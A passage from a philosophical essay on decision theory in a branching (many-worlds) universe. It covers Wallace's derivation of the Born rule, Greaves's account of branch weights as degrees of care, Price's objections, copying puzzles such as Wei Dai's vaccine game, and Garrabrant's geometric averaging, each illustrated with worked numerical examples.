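Now suppose the weights are unequal, and "up" has weight 2/3 and pays the prize. The successor who wins could make another measurement that splits her branch into two of weight 1/3, each with the prize. By branching indifference, she doesn't mind the split, so the bet is as good as one with three branches of weight 1/3 and a prize in two of them. Repeating this kind of step shows that two acts are equally good whenever they give each reward the same total weight.

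The rest of the proof follows von Neumann and Morgenstern, except that agreement between Ruth and her successors replaces the independence axiom. Any successor due £1,000 would just as happily take an equally good bet on £2,000, so by consistency over time Ruth can make that substitution in advance.

Wallace derives separability across branches from consistency over time and the claim that each successor considers only her own branch, instead of listing it as an assumption. Anyone who cares about how the branches compare will want to question one of those two premises.

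### Weights as degrees of care

It is still unclear what the weights measure. The philosopher Simon Saunders thinks Ruth should feel uncertain before a measurement, because she can expect to become one successor or the other but not both. Greaves replies that Ruth has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", and no further fact settles which of them is her. Each successor can wonder which branch she is in, but only after the measurement and before she looks at the device.

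On Greaves's account, the weights are degrees of care. Both successors will be related to Ruth in all the ways that normally make someone her future self, so she has reason to care about both. She uses the weights to trade one successor's interests against the other's. Greaves imagines a form you can sign before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor gets chocolate. If you don't, neither eats anything. Suppose chocolate has utility 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the spin-down branch has weight w, signing is worth w − (1 − w), so you should sign when w is more than ½. In Greaves's view, you would sign because you care more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not because you expect to be her.

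An obvious alternative is to care equally about every successor, however small her branch. Wallace shows that an agent who does this would want a successor who wins a prize to keep making measurements, even though the successor gets nothing from them. Suppose a measurement produces two branches, with a prize worth r in one of them. If branches count equally, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three branches have a prize, and the bet is worth 2r/3.

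Greaves and Wallace both add that branches can't be counted. Decoherence separates them only approximately, so a slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can give a very different number of branches. How finely to divide it is partly a matter of choice, and many of the processes that cause branching act on continuous quantities such as position. Changing the division has little effect on the total weight of the branches in which someone wins a prize, which is an advantage of using weights.

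But Greaves doesn't think Deutsch's argument forces anyone to accept the Born rule. The argument assumes that a rational agent doesn't care how a device makes a given measurement. Two devices can make the same measurement but produce different patterns of branches, and someone who cares about her successors might care about the pattern, so the assumption seems less harmless than it would if only one result occurred. Greaves therefore recommends accepting as more or less basic that a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to the weight of their branches. She compares this to self-interest, where there may be no deeper reason to care about a future person with your memories and character than that self-interest consists in doing so. I find the comparison helpful, but treating the rule as basic makes it much easier for a critic to reject, since he no longer has to find a fault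 in a proof.

### The man without legs

Price prefers Greaves's account to Saunders's but thinks it leads to a different conclusion. Averaging by weight is one way to rank whole collections of branches. Nothing about such a collection is uncertain, so someone who ranks collections differently isn't making a mistake about probability. Decision theory lets people care about anything real, and on this interpretation the whole collection is real. As Price puts it, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". He thinks this doesn't apply to ordinary gambling, because the prizes a gambler doesn't win never exist.

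He argues that only a metaphysician, not an ordinary gambler, would care directly about probabilities, whereas everyone cares about the kinds of people and pleasures that other branches contain. This is too hasty, because hospital staff who toss a coin to allocate the only available kidney care about the chance that the losing patient had, even if they have no interest in metaphysics.

Price's main example begins with a shark biting off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. He might lose the left leg too, or die under the anaesthetic, but these risks are small and he agrees. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, and the staff will hand him the consent form he remembers signing.

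Price is much less happy with this plan. He says it wouldn't help to know for certain that he would be the one with two legs, or that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight. He bases two separate objections on the case.

The first complaint is that a weighted sum always lets enough small gains outweigh one person's terrible loss, which is a familiar objection to adding up welfare across people. Price suggests that we might refuse to let any successor fall below some baseline just to give the others modest benefits. We might also mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck, and buy lottery tickets so that one successor is sure to win the jackpot while the rest lose very little.

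The second complaint is about weighting people's welfare by the weight of their branch. Before an ordinary operation, we more or less ignore a very improbable disaster because we are nearly certain that nobody will suffer it. In a branching universe, somebody will certainly suffer it, whatever the weight of his branch. Greaves says there is less of him, though he is no less real. Price can't see why our concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much of him there is.

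Some made-up utilities illustrate how the complaints differ. Let life with two legs have utility 100, life with one leg 80 and life with none 20, and let w be the weight of the branch with the legless man. The operation's average utility is 100(1 − w) + 20w, which is more than 80 when w is below ¼. Someone who objects only to summing might count each unit of loss below 80 twice, and would then agree to the operation only if w were below 1/7. Someone who objects only to weighting might add gains to losses but ignore the weights. She would compare a gain of 20 with a loss of 60 and refuse the operation even if w were one in a billion.

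The second person's decision depends on how she counts outcomes. If "two legs on a sunny day" and "two legs on a rainy day" count separately, the gains add up to 40, and with enough such distinctions she will agree to the operation after all. Price avoids this problem by giving every outcome a claim to be considered without assigning it a number. But his view gives her no way to decide when the claims conflict, and he admits that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy.

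I also think the example makes the objection look stronger than it is. The surgeons take a leg from one man to give it to another, and many people object to using someone like this even when the benefits are large. In ordinary branching, the successor who loses both legs has had a bad operation, and nobody took anything from him to benefit the others. So part of our discomfort at Price's clinic may not carry over to branches.

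### Five and five, or ten and nothing

We can set the weighting complaint aside by using two branches of equal weight. One act gives each successor 5 more years of good health. Another gives one successor 10 years and the other none. The average is 5 in both cases. Here are three people who would not be indifferent:

| What the person wants | 5 and 5, or 10 and 0? | Another of the person's preferences | Can one utility curve represent both? |
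|---|---|---|---|
| More for whoever has least | 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 over 5 and 5 | Yes |
| Equality between successors | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 over 10 and 5, but 10 and 10 over 5 and 10 | No |
| One long life guaranteed | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 over 0 and 0, but no preference between 10 and 0 and 10 and 10 | No |

The first person could use the square root of the years as her utility. Five years in each branch then averages 2.24, and ten years in one branch with none in the other averages 1.58. She doesn't need to compare her successors with each other, because extra years are worth more to a successor who has few, whatever happens in the other branch.

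The second person does compare them. In this person's view, raising the first successor from 5 years to 10 makes things worse if the other has 5 and better if the other has 10. A utility curve would have to rank 5 above 10 to fit the first judgment and 10 above 5 to fit the second. Price gives a similar example in which a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. He says many of us would consider the second option worse because it is unjust, even though no child gets less.

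The third person values giving one successor 10 years rather than none only if the other successor doesn't already have 10. No utility curve can represent this preference either, because it depends on the whole set of branches and can't be divided into a separate value for each one.

Some non-separable preferences show up only with three or more branches. Tom's dislike of gaps is one, as it was with states.

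### Wallace's replies

Wallace answers Price by pointing out that expected utility theory leaves people free to choose their utilities. Someone impressed by the example can make bad outcomes count for much more and good ones for less, and so reject many of the trades that bother Price. This is a good reply for the first person in the table, but it doesn't help the other two.

It also doesn't help someone who refuses to impose a dire punishment on any successor, however small the branch. She prefers a larger reward to a smaller one, but prefers the smaller one if the larger comes with a punishment of any nonzero weight, which violates continuity. Wallace argues that nobody could act on such a preference, because nobody can control an act precisely enough to keep the weight of every bad branch at exactly zero. He adds that infinite disutilities could accommodate the preference, but the mathematics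 would be harder.

His main defence against preferences about relations between branches is consistency over time. Suppose a quantum device replaces the bag, and blue pays £2,000 under both A and B. The device first separates blue from the other colours, and Tom's successor in the non-blue branch then chooses between A and B. Beforehand, Tom prefers A, so he wants this successor to choose it. But the successor no longer has blue to consider and prefers B, as Tom did when we took the blue balls out of the bag. The successor in the blue branch gets £2,000 either way. Tom therefore wants a result that neither of his successors wants.

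Wallace accepts that people sometimes plan against their later selves, for example by telling a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine. But he thinks this makes sense only as an exception. Branching happens constantly, so if Tom disagreed with his successors whenever he branched, we could hardly treat him as a single agent making plans. Under the philosopher David Albert's deliberately silly rule, for example, you care more about branches where you are fatter. You would want to fatten your lucky successors and put the unlucky ones on a diet, and you might have to hire minders to make them comply.

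A more attractive case comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like one successor to study each. Wallace asks what stops the historian from switching to physics, since this wouldn't hurt the physicist in the other branch. If she would switch, the student is inconsistent over time. If she wouldn't, "history, after this process chose it for me" must be a better outcome than plain physics, and expected utility theory can give it a higher utility. This again redescribes the outcome. The new description fits a student who is glad the decision was out of her hands, but not one who simply wanted someone to live each life.

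Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, questions whether it is irrational to disagree with one's successors. He describes an Egalitarian who prefers equally weighted payoffs of $2 and $3 to payoffs of $1 and $4. She wants her successors' successors to do equally well, as a grandmother might want for her grandchildren. Her successors don't share this concern, because each cares only about her own line. Finkelstein notes that someone who follows the Born rule is in a similar position, since she cares about the weights of the branches ahead of her, but her successors won't care about those weights and usually won't know them. He also points out that people don't make decisions trillions of times a second, even if they branch that often.

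His comparison only partly succeeds. Caring about weights doesn't by itself make Ruth want her successors to act against their own preferences, whereas the Egalitarian may want hers to. But the comparison is a fair reply to the claim that agency would be impossible. A person can manage occasional conflicts with her later selves, so Wallace would need to show that egalitarian preferences produce them too often.

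A more direct reply is that Elga's historian may refuse to switch because she still wants both lives to be lived and knows that a physicist already exists. She then ranks the whole collection as the original student did. Tom's successor can also choose A, because he takes into account the £2,000 that his counterpart has on blue. Machina gave a similar defence for ordinary risks, arguing that a risk someone has run still matters after it has passed. The defence is stronger here because the other branch still exists.

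This reply violates state supervenience, which limits an agent's preferences to the state of her own branch. Wallace defends the axiom by saying that differences in how acts would affect non-actual states are irrelevant. That is plausible for non-actual states, but other branches are actual. Price objects more generally that the axioms rest on an assumption he disputes, that utility belongs to what happens within a branch.

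But people who care about other branches face a practical difficulty, illustrated by another of Finkelstein's characters, the Stoic. He judges every act by the best prize that any successor gets. Whatever he does, quantum tunnelling puts all the money in the universe in his pocket in some branch of minuscule weight. So he ranks all acts equally, and Finkelstein argues that he satisfies all of Wallace's axioms while ignoring the Born rule. The Stoic shows that the axioms permit complete indifference between acts, which is a fairly small gap in the argument.

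But his case is also a warning to anyone who wants "at least one" successor to flourish, because in a branching universe some successor almost always will. Similarly, the gap between Tom's best and worst outcomes will be enormous whatever he chooses. Such preferences can guide a person's choices only if she ignores very small branches or gives them less importance, so she needs the weights even if she rejects the average. This is a good answer to Price's complaint about weighting, but it doesn't answer his complaint about summing.

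### Two copies and two vaccines

Copying people raises similar questions without quantum mechanics. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, considers cases where you know what the world is like but not where you are in it. Samuelson's defence of independence relied on only one possible world being real. But if you don't know which of two rooms you are in, both rooms are real, and what happens in one can affect how much you care about what happens in the other.

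In Dai's game, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. We add that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to do so. Since the copies are in identical situations, we assume that they press the same button.

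| Button | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Average number protected | Chance that someone is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Nobody | 1 | ½ |
| B | Nobody | Both | 1 | ½ |
| C | The original | The clone | 1 | 1 |

You should clearly press C, but averaging the copies' separate results makes the buttons tie, because every button gives each copy a ½ chance of protection. Dai explains that "immunizes me with vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. We could instead let the consequence cover both copies, but then it is the same in both rooms, and the probability of being in a particular room doesn't affect the calculation. Dai suggests that expected utility theory may not apply to this kind of uncertainty.

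I think we can solve the problem by treating what happens to both copies as a single consequence. Suppose a world has utility 0 if neither copy is protected, 1 if one is and 1.5 if both are. Buttons A and B then each have an expected utility of ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, and C has an expected utility of 1. C has the higher expected utility whenever protecting both copies has less than twice the utility of protecting one. This is still an ordinary average over the two possibilities for which vaccine works. The preference is non-separable across copies within a world, but it satisfies the independence axiom across possible worlds.

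The axioms still restrict what you can prefer under this redescription, because the buttons share outcomes, as when A and B can both lead to two protected copies. For example, if you rank C above both A and B, you must also rank it above a gamble between A and B.

The probability of being the original does matter to a selfish copy. Suppose vaccine A works with probability 0.6. Someone who cares only about her own protection has a 60% chance of being protected if she presses button A. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either copy, button C gives her a ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 50% chance, so she presses A. If she instead assigns the utilities above to whole worlds, A is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and C is still worth 1, so she presses C.

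You also have to choose a policy for both copies, not just a button for yourself. If you assume that your twin will press A, you will want to press B. But your twin will reason the same way, so you will both end up with vaccine B. One commenter on Dai's post proposed choosing among whole strategies, requiring copies who can't tell their situations apart to follow the same instructions.

An agent who chooses between policies can also have reason to randomise. Suppose button C is broken, and each copy tosses her own coin to decide between A and B. Half the time they get different vaccines, so one copy is sure to be protected. Otherwise they get the same vaccine, which has a ½ chance of working. Somebody is therefore protected with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, compared with ½ if both press A. With the utilities above, the policy is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875. A single toss that both copies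 could see would be worth only 0.75, because they would always get the same vaccine. So the copies use separate coins because this can produce a world in which each gets a different vaccine, whereas Diamond's hospital values the toss itself.

Sticking to a policy after learning something is more controversial. Commenters on Dai's post discuss counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying gets you nothing, and one commenter insists on keeping the $100 because the game is over. The copies with the vaccines don't face this conflict, because they learn nothing that could make them want to abandon the policy.

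Putting utility on whole worlds doesn't settle the dispute about branches as it does the vaccine game. In the vaccine game, we don't know which vaccine works, so we average over two possible worlds. If all the outcomes are branches of one universe and we know the quantum state, there is only one world, and its value can depend on the branches in any way we like. We get an average over branches only if the value of the universe is a weighted sum of the values of its branches, as Wallace holds and Price denies.

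### Geometric averages

In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up independence and using geometric averages. The geometric average of two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product, so 5 and 5 average to 5, while 10 and 0 average to 0. If the weights are unequal, you raise each number to the power of its weight and then multiply the results.

Taking the geometric average of what people get in different states or branches doesn't conflict with independence, because it ranks options the same way as the average logarithm, and the logarithm is a utility function. A gambler who maximises the geometric average of her wealth, a strategy called Kelly betting, therefore maximises expected utility. The method works badly for branches if any outcome has value 0, because one such branch makes the whole average 0, however small its weight, and almost every act in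 a branching universe has some branch that ends in disaster.

Independence fails when Garrabrant takes the geometric average of several parties' individual expected utilities. The 2025 post *unpacking geometric rationality* explains this as a form of Nash bargaining, in which people choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. When two parties have equal weight, this gives the same ranking as Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula with A set to 0. Contrary to the post, taking logarithms would not turn such a group into an expected-utility maximiser. It works in the wealth example, but here the logarithm applies to each person's expected utility, and the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms.

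Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. The husband prefers Boston and the wife prefers Atlanta. They may also get the chance to move to San Francisco, which the husband would like even more. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Husband | Wife | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Boston | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| San Francisco | 10 | 3 | 30 |

If San Francisco isn't available, they choose Boston over Atlanta. Now suppose they have an 80% chance of moving to San Francisco and must choose where to go otherwise. With Boston as the alternative, the husband's expected utility is 9.2 and the wife's is 3, for a product of 27.6. With Atlanta, they are 8.4 and 3.6, for a product of 30.24. So they now choose Atlanta, even though the only change is the same added chance of San Francisco in both options. The husband will probably get what he wants most, so they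 think it is fair for the wife to get her way if he doesn't.

They may also prefer a lottery to any certain outcome. If San Francisco is unavailable, a 75% chance of Boston and a 25% chance of Atlanta gives the husband 5 and the wife 3.75, for a product of 18.75, which is higher than the product for either city alone. The couple therefore violate independence in the way Diamond's hospital does, as well as in the way Allais's gamblers do.

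If the move to San Francisco falls through, a bookmaker could offer to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee, and they would accept if they compared the two cities afresh. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the policy they chose, because the other possibility served the husband's interests well. This is resolute choice again, and it is easier to defend for a couple than for a single gambler. The wife can say that she agreed to the plan partly because she would get Atlanta if the move fell through. But the husband can reply that he got only a chance of San Francisco, and people who care about results more than chances will sympathise with him.

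One clear advantage of the method is that the couple don't need to know whether a unit of utility means the same to both of them, because multiplying all of the wife's utilities by ten doesn't change any ranking. But the ranking can depend on where each scale's zero is. If we add 10 to all the husband's utilities, Atlanta scores 12 × 6 = 72 and Boston scores 16 × 3 = 48, so their choice changes from Boston to Atlanta. The method therefore needs a non-arbitrary zero for each scale, which expected utility theory does not.

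Nash bargaining sets the zero at what each person would get if they failed to agree. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that this zero is less clear with three or more people, because some of them could form a coalition without the others. We also have to exclude options that leave people worse off than their fallback, since two negative numbers have a positive product. Discovering a new option can reverse a group's ranking of the old ones, so its members may have to keep track of what else was possible.

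I think Garrabrant gives a good reason for a group to violate independence if its members have separate claims and can't easily compensate one another. The hospital has the same kind of reason for tossing a coin. He also wants to treat one person's competing desires as parties to a bargain, which is harder to justify. Someone who is torn between the sea and the mountains may enjoy having some of each, but her desire for the sea isn't a person who can be treated unfairly.
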